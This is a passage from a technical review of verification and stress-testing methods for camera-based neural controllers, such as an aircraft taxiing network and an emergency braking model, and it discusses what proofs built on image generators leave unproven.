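| 5 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 |

(An appendix table in the original publication swaps the labels for 5 and 20 commands per second. The main text has them right.)

The number of proved cells depends mainly on the time between roundings. It is 384 or 390 with 0.1 seconds between roundings, and 2,892 or 2,859 with 0.2 seconds. At 20 commands per second, simulations found failures in 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. At 5 commands per second, only 348 remained undecided. But a car that updates its braking less often reacts later, and simulations found failures in 4.4% more cells at 5 commands per second than at 20.

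Cai and colleagues also analyzed a version with color images. Its generator and controller together have 22 convolutional layers and two self-attention layers, the kind used in transformers. At 10 commands per second, the three-step method proved 5,707 cells safe and left 7.8% of all cells undecided. The analysis took 3,609 hours, compared with 374 for the gray version.

These proofs cover very little variation in the images. The generators have four latent variables, which follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but the proofs restrict each one to between −0.01 and 0.01. Only about four in a billion random draws have all four values in that range.

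### Resolving the whole gray benchmark

Akinwande and colleagues study the gray version at 20 commands per second, with the same generator and latent range. They analyze each cell separately and do not round to the grid between steps.

The program first tries to falsify each cell with 5,000 random runs. A forward analysis then computes bounds on distance and speed step by step, and verifies the cell if these bounds guarantee that the speed reaches zero before the distance can. If the bounds are too loose, the program adjusts the lines that enclose each ReLU unit, or divides the cell into smaller parts (up to 36 for most cells and up to 144 for three of them). Symbolic analysis unrolls several steps, as before. Finally, a backward analysis starts from the collision and computes a set containing every state that could still lead to it in the remaining time. If the forward set at some step lies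 entirely outside this set, the cell is safe.

The procedure proved 6,536 cells safe and falsified 3,464, leaving none undecided:

| Analysis | Cells decided |
|---|---|
| Falsification | 3,464 unsafe |
| Forward analysis | 2,208 safe |
| Adjusted bounds and smaller parts | 551 safe |
| Symbolic analysis | 3 safe |
| Backward analysis | 3,774 safe |

Of the 3,868 cells that the earlier method could not resolve, 3,867 turned out to be safe, so the method had failed on them because its reachable sets were too loose, not because the controller was poor. The whole analysis took 1,043 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor) and resolved the first 80% of the cells in 160 of those hours.

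Many of these verdicts do not depend on the camera. The modeled car decelerates at 2.53 m/s² even if the controller never brakes, far faster than an ordinary car when coasting. From 10 meters per second, it stops in about 20 meters. By the same calculation, the car stops in time from 3,776 cells of the grid whatever the network does. This is almost the number of cells that backward analysis decided, which suggests that it mainly identified cells where the image makes no difference. Backward analysis also decided all 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had proved at this rate.

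About 3,300 other cells contain states from which even full braking comes too late. The network's output therefore decides the outcome in only about 2,900 cells, and the proofs cover roughly 95% of those.

### A latent variable with a physical meaning

For the color version at 20 commands per second, the generator released with the benchmark produced a problem too large for the memory of an Nvidia H100 processor. Akinwande and colleagues replaced that generator with a stochastic world model, a small image generator whose only latent variable is the height of the sun.

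The model first turns the distance into a coarse grid of image features and enlarges it in three stages. The sun's height *z* then adjusts each channel *h* of the features by

(1 + *γ*(*z*)) *h* + *β*(*z*)

where *γ* and *β* are linear functions. The distance thus determines where things are in the picture, and the sun changes how they look. The same adjustment acts once more on the finished image. Verifiers can bound these operations with standard methods.

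The training pictures come from 240 simulated drives in CARLA, each with the sun at a fixed height between 0 and 90 degrees. The model has about 29,000 parameters, and its root-mean-square pixel error on new pictures was 0.118. The earlier color generator had 3.86 million parameters and an error of 0.191. During verification, the sun can change height at every step, so the proof covers more cases than it needs to. The model does not include rain, fog or other vehicles.

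The procedure proved 4,677 cells safe and falsified 3,498 in 550 GPU-hours, deciding 82% of the benchmark. It had not yet analyzed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825 cells. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the whole grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours if the last cells are as slow as in the gray version. The car's motion is the same as before, so the undecided cells are probably all among the 2,900 or so where the network matters. If so, the procedure has decided just over a third of those.

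The result also applies to a simpler perception network than the original, with convolutional layers instead of attention. In a test with 10 GPU-hours for each network, the procedure verified 120 cells with the convolutional network, 55 with an attention network of similar size and 10 with the original attention network. The original was more accurate, with an average distance error of 17 centimeters, compared with 38 for the convolutional network.

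Two gaps remain besides the accuracy of the world model. The program computes its bounds in ordinary single-precision arithmetic, and Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that the bounds account for rounding errors. They also do not yet know why symbolic analysis contributed so little, although it avoids the error that builds up from step to step.

Keeping the connections between steps is difficult even without a camera. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) study controllers that receive the state directly, and they still call scalability "the central obstacle." Solvers that search through combinations of cases cannot handle large networks, while solvers that pass bounds from layer to layer lose too much precision. The paper proposes bounding the whole loop over several steps and splitting cases only where the bounds are too loose.

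### World models without latent variables

Geng and colleagues remove the latent variables, so their deterministic world model produces exactly one 96-by-96 grayscale image for each state. On CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, the range of computed robustness was 69 times narrower than with a generator that has two latent variables. On the other three tasks, it was about 2 to 4 times narrower. Without latent variables, however, the proof does not cover changes in lighting or weather.

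They compared four ways of computing the sets. For their own braking task, the results for a single box of starting states were:

| Method | Average width of the robustness range | Time per box |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.96 | 0.1 seconds |
| Linear bounds, mixed forward and backward | 0.62 | 1.9 seconds |
| Linear bounds, fully backward (CROWN) | 0.23 | 98 seconds |
| Star sets | 0.21 | 149 seconds |

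Star sets gave the tightest result here, but on MountainCar they took almost 13 minutes per box. Covering all the starting states takes thousands of such calculations, so Geng and colleagues use the faster linear bounds and divide the boxes that remain undecided.

It is not obvious how to divide a box of states. CartPole has four state variables, and halving the range of each turns one box into 16. The current image shows the cart's position and the pole's angle but not their speeds, so a rule based only on that image never divides the cart's speed, even though this speed soon changes the image. That rule left 86% of the starting states undecided.

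Geng and colleagues' method tries a cut along each variable, simulates one run from the center of each half, and adds up the differences between the controller's actions in the two runs. It then cuts along the variable with the largest total. This reduced the undecided share of CartPole to 8% within 800 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 22% when the program halved every variable.

In the braking task, 56% was still undecided after the same time. The starting range was also much smaller than the other braking benchmark's, covering only distances from 6 to 8 meters and speeds from 6 to 6.4 meters per second. Two further variables describe how strongly the car brakes and how fast it slows on its own.

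Geng and colleagues also measured where the excess comes from. For boxes that span 10% of the starting range in each variable, the image generator and the controller together caused 83% to 96% of it, depending on the task. For boxes that span 1%, the two caused 36% to 62%. Better bounds on the equations of motion would therefore remove little of the excess for the large boxes.

### Approximating the controller with smaller ones

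*Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) avoids bounding images by training several small networks to imitate an image controller. Each network covers part of the starting states and takes the state as input instead of an image, so existing tools can compute its reachable sets. The researchers then measure how far the original controller departs from the imitation and enlarge the reachable sets by that amount.

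They run both controllers from 60 random starting states in each region and record the largest distance between the two trajectories. For 95% confidence, they take the value with rank

⌈(60 + 1) × 0.95⌉ = 58

that is, the third largest of the 60. This procedure, called conformal prediction, ensures that a new random start stays within the margin with a probability of at least 95%. The published theorem goes further and applies the 95% to the entire reachable set. That does not follow, since two of the 60 sampled runs may already lie outside the margin.

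The method was nevertheless reliable in tests on a pendulum, MountainCar and CartPole. It verified 72% to 79% of the cells that simulations showed to be safe, and at least 98% of its "safe" verdicts agreed with the simulations. Each task took about six hours. An alternative that enlarges the range of actions instead of the trajectories verified only 27% of the safe cells for MountainCar, because it adds the extra uncertainty again at every step.

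### Bounding a robot's actions

Networks that control robot arms from images are often much larger than those in the driving studies. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, study how much such a network's actions change when its camera has shifted by up to 1 millimeter and 1 degree in each direction. They leave the large image network, ResNet18, unchanged and compress its output to 32 numbers. They pass sets only through the small network that takes these numbers and outputs the next ten actions.

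The sets are zonotopes, which are star sets whose coefficients can each vary freely between −1 and 1. Training penalizes output sets that become too wide. However, Huang and colleagues base the final guarantee on samples. For 200 starting situations, they shift the camera at random and record the largest change in any action. The 99% limit on this change had a median of 0.111 over three training runs, compared with 0.191 for ordinary training. In every run, the arm still completed its task in at least 85% of attempts.

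The test compares actions at recorded states without computing where the changed actions would take the arm, so errors cannot build up and the result is not closed-loop. The computed sets are also too loose to replace the samples. Even after the special training, they were typically 16 times as wide as the largest change an automated attack could find.

### How far the methods reach

| Study and task | Image size | Network | State variables | Horizon | Time | Share resolved |
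|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, taxiing | 8 × 16, gray | Fully connected | 2 | Unlimited | 3,955 hours | Final set of 240 cells |
| Cai and colleagues, braking at 10 Hz | 32 × 32, gray | Convolutional | 2 | Unlimited | 374 hours | 93% |
| Cai and colleagues, braking at 10 Hz | 32 × 32, color | With attention | 2 | Unlimited | 3,609 hours | 92% |
| Akinwande and colleagues, braking at 20 Hz | 32 × 32, gray | Convolutional | 2 | 11.9 seconds | 1,043 GPU-hours | 100% |
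| Akinwande and colleagues, braking at 20 Hz | 32 × 32, color | Convolutional | 2 | 11.9 seconds | 550 GPU-hours | 82% |
| Geng and colleagues, CartPole with a world model | 96 × 96, gray | Convolutional | 4 | 0.4 seconds | 800 seconds | 92% |
| Geng and colleagues, braking with a world model | 96 × 96, gray | Convolutional | 4 | 2 seconds | 800 seconds | 44% |
| Geng and colleagues, MountainCar with small controllers | Thousands of inputs | Convolutional | 2 | 60 steps | 5.8 hours | 72% of safe cells |

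Time is the main limit on the two-step taxiing method, because every unrolled step adds another copy of the networks and two more latent variables. The method also requires a small network with only ReLU units. In the larger braking benchmark, the type of network matters most. The analysis took almost ten times as long for the version with color images and attention layers as for the grayscale convolutional version.

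The number of state variables limits every method that divides the state space. At 100 intervals per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells and four give 100 million. The gray braking benchmark took about 6 minutes per cell on average, so 100 million cells would take one processor roughly 1,200 years. Verification with the deterministic world models avoids a uniform grid, but with a 2-second horizon it still gave a conclusive result for less than half of a small range of braking states in the time allowed.

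Image size is a minor problem for the small imitating controllers, because the researchers only run the image network and never compute bounds on its output. Sampling limits how far this approach scales. The pendulum needed 64 regions with sampled runs in each, and CartPole, which has four state variables, needed 625.

Image size still limits the other methods. The largest images in the table have 9,216 pixel values, whereas Boeing's TaxiNet takes 216,000 as input. The hand-built camera networks for landing do not solve this problem, because they too become very large at higher resolutions.

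## Listing what a simplified image model leaves unproven

Akinwande and colleagues fully resolved their emergency braking grid, which is the most complete of these results, but the car in it sees generated images. They state that no formal guarantee connects their image models to the camera. To learn what such a proof implies for a real vehicle, someone has to list how the model's images differ from the vehicle's camera images and decide whether each difference makes the car look safer or less safe than it is.

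In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, their 2025 survey, Li and colleagues describe the step from model to vehicle as an implication:

(*m*, *x* satisfy *Ĝ*) and (*A* holds) ⇒ (*w*, *e* satisfy *G*)

*Ĝ* is the guarantee proved for a model *m* with its training data and other design material *x*. *G* is the matching claim about the real system *w* in its environment *e*, and *A* is the set of assumptions that link *Ĝ* to *G*. If an assumption is false, the vehicle may still be safe, but the proof no longer gives a reason to think so.

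The survey extracted 423 assumptions and labeled them by subject. Modeling accounted for 53.8% of the labels, and sensing and perception for only 8.5%. Perception assumptions were also less common alongside safety guarantees than alongside feasibility or performance guarantees, although failing to detect an obstacle is plainly a safety problem. Li and colleagues sorted the assumptions by hand and warn that their broad label for abstractions may include some that belong under sensing, so the 8.5% could be too low.

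### An audit in six steps

1. Follow a picture from the scene through the lens, the sensor and the image processing to the network. At each stage, write down what the real vehicle has and what the proof has in its place.
2. Cross out differences that disappear on the vehicle. If the aircraft itself shrinks its pictures to 128 gray values, the small picture is part of the aircraft.
3. For each remaining difference, compare the steering commands possible at a state on the real vehicle with those possible in the model. A simplification is conservative if the real commands always lie inside the modeled ones. It is optimistic if it leaves out real pictures, so that real commands may fall outside. Its direction is unknown if it exchanges some pictures or commands for others.
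4. Turn every optimistic or unknown simplification into an assumption that an observation could refute.
5. Test each assumption on pictures that played no part in building the model, or restrict the vehicle to conditions in which it holds.
6. Rewrite the guarantee with the remaining assumptions in the same sentence.

Step 3 compares commands rather than pictures, so the image model can leave out details that have little effect on the commands. Fremont and colleagues at first varied the position and appearance of a tire mark on the runway, then left the mark out because experiments showed that it hardly affected TaxiNet. Those experiments justify the omission only for that network.

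For step 4, the statement "the generated pictures are realistic" is too vague to be useful. Li and colleagues excluded such vague statements from their count, such as an assumption that the environment behaves reasonably. They cite a better assumption from a proof about missing measurements, that at most *k* of any *m* consecutive measurements are lost, which an engineer can check against a log.

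Making an image model conservative in one respect does not make up for real conditions it omits in another. A latent range twice as wide as necessary adds many images to the model but may add none that resemble low sun on wet asphalt. A failing run in a conservative model may also be an artifact, whereas a model that contains only real images and real motion produces only real failures, even if it omits some conditions.

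### Which way common simplifications err

| Simplification | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Picture reduced to 128 gray values | Exact if the vehicle does the same, unknown for Boeing's network | Another network uses other details |
| Generator trained on one stretch of runway in one kind of light | Optimistic | Leaves out other places, weather and times of day |
| Network made smaller to suit the verifier | Exact if the vehicle uses the small one, otherwise unknown | New errors replace old ones |
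| Ideal lines without noise | Optimistic | Leaves out worn paint, reflections and sensor noise |
| Fixed rendered scene | Optimistic | Leaves out whatever moves or changes |
| Image statistics that never change | Unknown | New conditions may be easier or harder |
| Latent variables free to change at every step | Conservative | Adds sequences that cannot occur |
| Pixels that vary independently within bounds | Conservative | Adds pictures that no camera position gives |

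Boeing's input has 216,000 color values, almost 1,700 times as many as the Stanford network's. Reducing the input does not weaken the proof for an aircraft that uses the Stanford network, but it makes some real events harder to model. Julian and colleagues average only the 16 brightest of the 256 pixels in each block. A dark skid mark therefore changes little as long as 16 bright pixels remain, but a small reflection from a puddle can turn a whole block from dark to white by covering 6% of it. Julian and colleagues name both skid marks and puddles as disturbances that a real taxiway would add.

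The difference in network size is even larger. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes an industrial taxiing network with about 100 layers and more than two million parameters. The Stanford network has about 750 parameters, based on its published layout. A small network may make more or fewer mistakes than a large one, and in different places, so a proof about one does not bound the other's errors. The same applies to the convolutional network that Akinwande and colleagues substituted in the color braking benchmark.

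The taxiing proof does not cover random noise in the camera picture. *SAVER* (2024), a paper on a toolbox that verifies networks by sampling, adds such noise to every pixel of the reduced picture. An aircraft with the benchmark's control law starts 5 meters from the centerline and taxis from 322 to 422 meters along the runway used for the taxiing proof. The probability that it ends within 1 meter of the centerline is below the required 90%. This does not contradict the taxiing proof, which has a limit of 10 meters, but it shows that a result for clean pictures does not automatically extend to a noisy sensor and a stricter requirement.

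Models of a fixed scene omit noise and other variation. Peper and colleagues object that detailed models of particular vision systems, such as landing cameras, do not generalize to real-world systems, and that nobody had studied how the existing perception contracts and probability tables hold up when the images' statistics change. Even the braking model that includes a variable sun was trained on a single simulated town.

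### The taxiing proof and the runway intersection

In simulation, TaxiNet did worst where another runway crosses the one it was following, and both the centerline and the edge markings disappear from view. It is tempting to conclude that the taxiing proof overlooked this failure. The two studies have little in common, however:

| | Taxiing proof (Katz and colleagues) | Simulation (Fremont and colleagues) |
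|---|---|---|
| Runway | Runway 04, Grant County International Airport | Airport not named |
| Stretch | About 300 to 500 m along | Starts anywhere in the first 2,000 m |
| Light and weather | Other weather and times of day left to future work | 6 am to 6 pm, six cloud types, rain |
| Network | Stanford network, 8 × 16 gray values | Berkeley copy of Boeing's TaxiNet |
| Motion | Two kinematic equations | X-Plane |
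| Limit | 10 m | 1.5 m, after 10 s to get there |

The intersection is about 1,450 meters along its runway. If both studies used the same runway and measured from the same end, it is about 950 meters beyond the last training picture. If the runways differ, the generator has no connection with that intersection. The recall metric used by Katz and colleagues could not have revealed the gap, because it compares the generator only with its own training pictures.

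The proof covers the crossing only if, for each offset and heading, the generator happens to produce an image that makes the Stanford network steer as it would at the crossing. An engineer could check this by running the network on X-Plane images of the crossing and looking for steering angles outside the ranges computed for the cells.

Such angles would reveal a gap in the proof, but whether the aircraft leaves the runway depends on how long the error lasts. Suppose the network always estimates an offset of 3 meters and a heading error of zero when no markings are in view. The controller then steers 2.2 degrees to one side, and an aircraft that starts on the centerline reaches the edge of the runway after about 10 seconds, or 51 meters of taxiing. If the markings reappeared after half that distance, the aircraft would be about 2.5 meters from the centerline and pointing 11 degrees outward,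 and with correct estimates it would recover.

TaxiNet's failure does not refute the proof, because the Stanford network is a different network trained on different pictures and might handle the crossing well. Julian and colleagues tested it in simulation between 9 am and 3 pm under four kinds of cloud, which provides some evidence about lighting that the generator may not reproduce. Their tests did not cover the early morning, when TaxiNet consistently failed to track the centerline.

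### Lasting conditions and latent variables

A shadow or a low sun lasts for many pictures, yet the proofs with image generators let the latent variables change at every step. This is not a gap. The proof holds for every sequence

*z*₀, *z*₁, *z*₂, … with each *z*ₜ in *Z*

where *Z* is the permitted range. A sun that stays at 20 degrees is the sequence 20, 20, 20, …, which is one of them. The impossible sequences that the proof also covers can only make safety harder to prove.

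A probability model that draws conditions independently at each step assigns almost no probability to the sun staying low for many steps. The proof over all sequences has to hold even for the worst one, however improbable it is.

This does not help with anything outside *Z*. Varying or repeating sun heights cannot produce rain, or any other condition missing from the images the model can generate. The model also may not generate everything that the name of a range suggests. "Sun between 0 and 90 degrees" covers only the streets and shadows that the model learned to generate at those heights, not a different street at the same hour.

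### What each kind of proof entitles one to say

The last step of the audit is to write the guarantee as one sentence that is true as it stands. For the main kinds of proof, the strongest such sentences are roughly these:

| Proof | Strongest true sentence |
|---|---|
| Trained generator, taxiing (Katz and colleagues) | An aircraft that obeys the kinematic equations and starts in a safe cell stays within 10 m of the centerline, if every picture is one the generator can draw for the current state with latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8. |
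| World model, color braking (Akinwande and colleagues) | From each of 4,677 cells, the modeled car stops before the obstacle for every sequence of sun heights from 0° to 90°, as the world model draws them and apart from rounding errors. |
| Exact scene (Habeeb and colleagues) | A point-sized drone that starts anywhere in a given small cube reaches the target plane without touching a triangle of this scene. |
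| Perception contract (Li and colleagues) | The modeled aircraft stays inside its boxes as long as every estimate lies inside its ball. |
| Verified sample of starts (Ma and colleagues) | With the stated confidence, at least the stated share of starts drawn like the sample keep the modeled vehicle in its lane for *K* steps, on generated pictures. |
| Table of perception errors (Păsăreanu and colleagues) | If errors are independent and occur at the measured rates, the 15-class model leaves the taxiway within 29 actions with a probability of 21%. |
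| Robustness around one photograph | No change of at most *δ* to each pixel of this photograph changes the output by *ε* or more. |

Each sentence becomes false or unsupported if it is shortened to "the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway", without its conditions. More computing does not remove the conditions. Smaller cells can add starting states to the safe set, but they do not change the condition on the pictures.

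### Whether a simplified proof is worth having

One argument for these proofs is that they cover more than simulation can. A single verified cell contains infinitely many starting states, each with a vast number of possible image sequences, and simulation can try only some of them. Attempting a proof can also expose faults. For example, the search for safe lighting on the landing approach exposed a problem with glare. Akinwande and colleagues cite work in which failures found in a learned world model also occurred in the real system.

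A proof that models the camera with an image generator doesn't establish that the controller can handle every picture the camera might take, because nobody knows whether the generator can produce them all. Nobody could define that set of pictures before the proof, and it is still undefined afterward. Such a proof is therefore not enough on its own to justify operating the system. This gap matters much less when the proof is used to find faults or compare two designs.

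Moving the uncertainty to the image model makes it easier to test. An engineer can check whether the model includes a single picture, taken at a known position, while a pilot steers. Testing whether the controller is safe requires whole runs, some of which end off the pavement.

### Evidence that could link model and camera

The existing evidence is modest. Katz and colleagues compared the control network's estimates on X-Plane images and generated ones, and found errors of similar size. They also simulated runs from nine starting positions with both kinds of image, and the paths looked alike. They report that narrowing the latent range did not significantly reduce recall. These tests all compare the generator with a simulator, so whether X-Plane images match those from a real camera remains untested. Julian and colleagues suggest using a real aircraft to check the simulator.

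For braking, the most complete proof uses one of the weakest image models. The generator in the fully resolved gray benchmark has a root-mean-square pixel error of 0.186 and a structural similarity of 0.449, where 1 means identical pictures. Akinwande and colleagues observe that the generator gets the average brightness right but loses the structure of the scene. Their own gray world model has a structural similarity of 0.713, but they did not use it for that proof.

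Checking steering commands over whole runs would provide a stronger link. Suppose a pilot taxis 300 times in the intended conditions, and every picture gives a command inside the range computed for its cell. Then, with 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of such runs contain a picture whose command falls outside that range. This figure applies to the controller only if the controller visits states similar to the pilot's, so the pilot would have to include large offsets and headings. Letting the controller drive 300 times without a failure would support the same 1% limit without a proof, but the picture check can reveal a gap in the proof before any aircraft leaves the runway.

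Li and colleagues also ask researchers to show how a guarantee changes as its sensing assumptions become tighter or looser. For taxiing, they could repeat the proof with several latent ranges and with increasing pixel noise. Katz and colleagues list combining generated variation and noise as future work.

During operation, a monitor can watch for pictures unlike the training data. Asaadi and colleagues include such a detector in their probability model of taxiing. When it reports an outlier, the model stops treating the picture as good evidence of the aircraft's position. For unfamiliar inputs, the part of the model that predicts the next position assigns equal probabilities to all nine classes of offset. Seven of those classes lie within the 2-meter limit, so this part alone would give a 78% probability that the aircraft is close enough to the centerline, even with no information about where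 it is.

Spacecraft pose estimation shows how large the gap between rendered and real images can be. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) describes sets of poses meant to contain a spacecraft's true pose with a chosen probability. When the sets were calibrated on synthetic images, up to 43.5% of the real test images led to silent failures, in which the set looked valid but excluded the true pose. Calibrating on synthetic images that a network had translated to look real reduced this to at most 3.3%, without any labeled real images. The method restored the intended coverage only when the chosen error rate was 10% or higher. At a 10% error rate, a controller that uses 40 images in a run would get about four sets that miss the true state.

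## Searching a simulator for failures and retraining the network

An engineer who only wants to find failures can let the vehicle's real network steer from pictures that a simulator renders, instead of using a simplified camera, while a program varies the conditions until a run violates the requirement. The program runs the vehicle's software without analyzing it, so this works even with a very large network. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three goals for such a program: finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating the probability of failure.

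### Over 4,000 runs with TaxiNet

Fremont and colleagues tested TaxiNet with VerifAI, a toolkit that chooses test conditions, runs the simulator and scores the result. They described the conditions in Scenic, a programming language in which a short program defines a probability distribution over scenes. Six quantities varied:

| Condition | How the program chose it |
|---|---|
| Sideways position | Anywhere up to 8 m from the centerline |
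| Distance along the runway | Anywhere from 0 to 2,000 m |
| Heading | Anywhere up to 30° to either side |
| Time of day | Anywhere from 6 am to 6 pm |
| Clouds | Six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | None in two thirds of runs, otherwise 25% to 100% intensity with suitable clouds |

Each run lasted 30 seconds and received a robustness score. For the 10-second version of Boeing's requirement, the score is 1.5 meters minus the largest offset after the first 10 seconds. A largest offset of 0.9 meters gives a score of 0.6, and one of 31.5 meters gives −30. When failures are rare, a search program can use these scores to move toward conditions in which the aircraft barely passes. Random sampling was enough here because only 55.2% of the runs met the requirement and 9.1% left the runway.

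### From failures to causes

VerifAI saved the conditions and score of every run in a table, and Fremont and colleagues plotted the score against each condition. TaxiNet passed almost every run in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning. At 8 am it did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, and at 2 pm the reverse was true. Performance was similar for all starting points along the runway except those between about 1,350 and 1,500 meters, where the typical score was around −30. These points are close to the runway crossing at about 1,450 meters, where the markings disappear from view.

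The poor results on clear afternoons were puzzling because the pictures were bright and sharp, and TaxiNet did very well at noon, when the light is brightest. The researchers compared pictures from different times and noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the frame shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter.

To test this explanation, they fixed the aircraft's starting position, kept the sky clear and varied only the time of day. They ran the series once as usual and once with shadows switched off in X-Plane. Without shadows, the strong afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

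The evidence for the other two causes is weaker. Fremont and colleagues attribute the early-morning failures to dim light but did not test this separately. A low sun also changes the direction of the light. The position of the crossing matches the failures closely, but no one tested the network with the missing markings restored.

The repeated runs with the true offset and heading showed that all these failures depended on errors by the network. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes the same test for a car in the CARLA simulator. The car was safe in all 54 scenarios when it had perfect observations, but it hit the vehicle in front or left its lane in 45 of them when it used its learned perception.

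Such a test shows where the error arises, but the best repair may be in another part of the system. For example, a controller that averages several estimates might tolerate a brief error without any change to the network. In the CARLA study, a module that corrected the estimates during the drive made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe. In the other 12, the true state lay outside the module's range of possible states.

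### Retraining TaxiNet

Fremont and colleagues then used Scenic to produce new training pictures. The generic, Halton and specialized networks in this table were each trained on a new set the same size as the original. The three extended networks are copies of the generic network, trained for 20 more rounds on the generic network's pictures plus 20% extra.

| Network | Training pictures | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
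|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Generic | Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton | Evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Specialized | Half from 1,200 to 1,600 m, 35% from the first 400 m | 86% | 0.5% |
| Extended | Extra pictures from random conditions | 85% | Not stated |
| Extended | Extra pictures from learned failure conditions | 82% | Not stated |
| Extended | Extra pictures from the runway crossing | 73% | Not stated |

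The Halton network is named after a sampling method that spreads samples evenly instead of drawing them at random. If both figures come from about 4,000 runs, the difference between 82% and 83% could easily be due to chance. The difference in runway departures, roughly 156 runs against 24, is much too large to be due to chance. Retraining also made performance consistent across times of day and all cloud types.

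The crossing remained a problem for the Halton network. The specialized network rarely left the runway there, but it still typically strayed several meters from the centerline. It did worse than the generic and Halton networks over the rest of the runway. It was trained on only a quarter as many pictures from the stretch between 400 and 1,200 meters, and Fremont and colleagues suggest that a larger training set might be necessary.

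The "learned failure conditions" come from cross-entropy sampling, which repeatedly shifts the distribution of test conditions toward those with the worst scores. After about 1,200 runs with the generic network, it placed 79% of the starts between 1,400 and 1,600 meters, a stretch that random sampling would choose 10% of the time. This locates the worst failure without anyone looking at a plot. But the method had almost stopped testing most of the runway, so it could have missed a second, milder problem there.

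The extra pictures of the crossing did surprisingly great harm, given that the specialized network was the best of all. The proportion of such pictures cannot explain this, because about 25% of the pictures in both training sets came from between 1,350 and 1,550 meters. Either of two other differences could explain it. The specialized network learned from its set from the beginning, whereas the extended network had already finished training on another set. The researchers also added crossing pictures to the extended network's validation set, which they use to monitor training.

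All these success rates are for one runway, and the same Scenic program generated both the generic network's training pictures and its test runs, so the rates do not show how a retrained network would perform at another airport. Fremont and colleagues consider a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, though they note that TaxiNet is a prototype that Boeing does not intend to deploy.

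### Adaptive stress testing

Julian and colleagues looked for the most likely failure instead of sampling conditions at random. In their method, adaptive stress testing, a program disturbs the camera picture at every step and learns which sequence of disturbances steers the aircraft off the taxiway. It receives these rewards:

- 0 when the aircraft leaves the taxiway
- log *p*(*a*) for each earlier step, where *p*(*a*) is the likelihood of the disturbance *a*
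- a large penalty if the run ends without a failure, which grows with the aircraft's distance from failing

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sequence with the highest total is the most likely one that ends in failure. These probabilities are assumed rather than measured from a camera. They treat the steps as independent and follow a bell curve in which small disturbances are more likely than large ones.

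Julian and colleagues let the search program choose only a direction and a strength *δ*, because choosing all 128 pixel changes would give it far too many options. The verifier Marabou then finds the most damaging pixel changes. Marabou can only check whether the rudder command can change by a given amount, so ten copies test different amounts in parallel to narrow down the largest possible change.

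One version of the search builds a tree of disturbance sequences from a start near the centerline. At each branch, it takes the option *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* √(log *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *a*))

where *Q* is the estimated reward, *N*(*s*) counts the visits to the state *s*, and *N*(*s*, *a*) counts how often the search has tried *a* there. The second term is large for options that the search has rarely tried. Another version, deep Q-learning, trains a neural network to estimate *Q* and can then attack from any starting state.

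| Search | Strengths and directions to choose from | Limit on *δ* | Steps to failure | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 2 | 0.028 | 26 | −126 |
| Tree | 2 | 0.035 | 21 | −148 |
| Tree | 2 | 0.040 | 11 | −98 |
| Tree | 6 | 0.035 | 46 | −250 |
| Deep Q-learning | 2 | 0.035 | 28 | −197 |
| Deep Q-learning | 6 | 0.035 | 27 | −167 |
| Tree, random pictures instead of Marabou | Not stated | 0.035 | No failure | None |

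The failure with the weakest disturbances is not the most likely one. Each disturbance is less likely at a limit of 0.040 than at 0.028, but the whole sequence is more likely because the aircraft leaves the taxiway after 11 steps instead of 26.

The tree search with six options did not find the most likely failure sequence. The sequence it found has a log-likelihood of −250, even though two of the six options had been enough to produce a failure with a log-likelihood of −148. This sequence is longer than the one found with two options, but the aircraft behaves similarly, swinging back and forth across the centerline until it leaves the taxiway. The tree search took 1 to 6 hours, and deep Q-learning took 24 to 36 hours.

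No weather or paint would change each pixel exactly as Marabou does, so the failing runs are unrealistic. They are still useful for finding weaknesses, such as the network's trouble in the gaps between centerline dashes.

### Computing the unsafe states from simulator pictures

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, map all the starting states from which a vehicle will fail. They take the taxiing aircraft, its control law and its network from Katz and colleagues, but use X-Plane pictures instead of a trained generator. Their state includes the distance along the runway, which determines whether the camera sees a dash or a gap. In fixed light, each state therefore has just one picture.

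Let *l*(*x*) be the distance from state *x* to the runway's edge, with a negative value for an aircraft beyond the edge. The method computes *V*(*x*, *t*), the smallest value of *l* that the aircraft will reach between time *t* and the end of the run. If *V* is zero or less, the aircraft leaves the runway. The function satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation

min{∂*V*/∂*t* + ∇*V* · *f*(*x*, *u*(*x*)), *l*(*x*) − *V*} = 0

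where *u*(*x*) is the steering command at *x* and *f* describes the aircraft's motion. At the end of the run, *V* equals *l*.

In words, *V* stays constant along the aircraft's path until the aircraft makes its closest approach to the edge. From any point where the aircraft will never be closer than it is now, *V* equals its present distance. For example, if an aircraft is 4 meters from the edge and will come as close as 1 meter before turning back, *V* is 1 until it reaches that closest point. As the aircraft then moves away for good, *V* rises with its distance.

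A program solves the equation backward from the end of the run on a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 states. For each of these 1.03 million states, X-Plane renders an image, and the network computes a command from it. The grid points are 22 centimeters apart across the runway, 1.5 meters along it and 0.56 degrees in heading.

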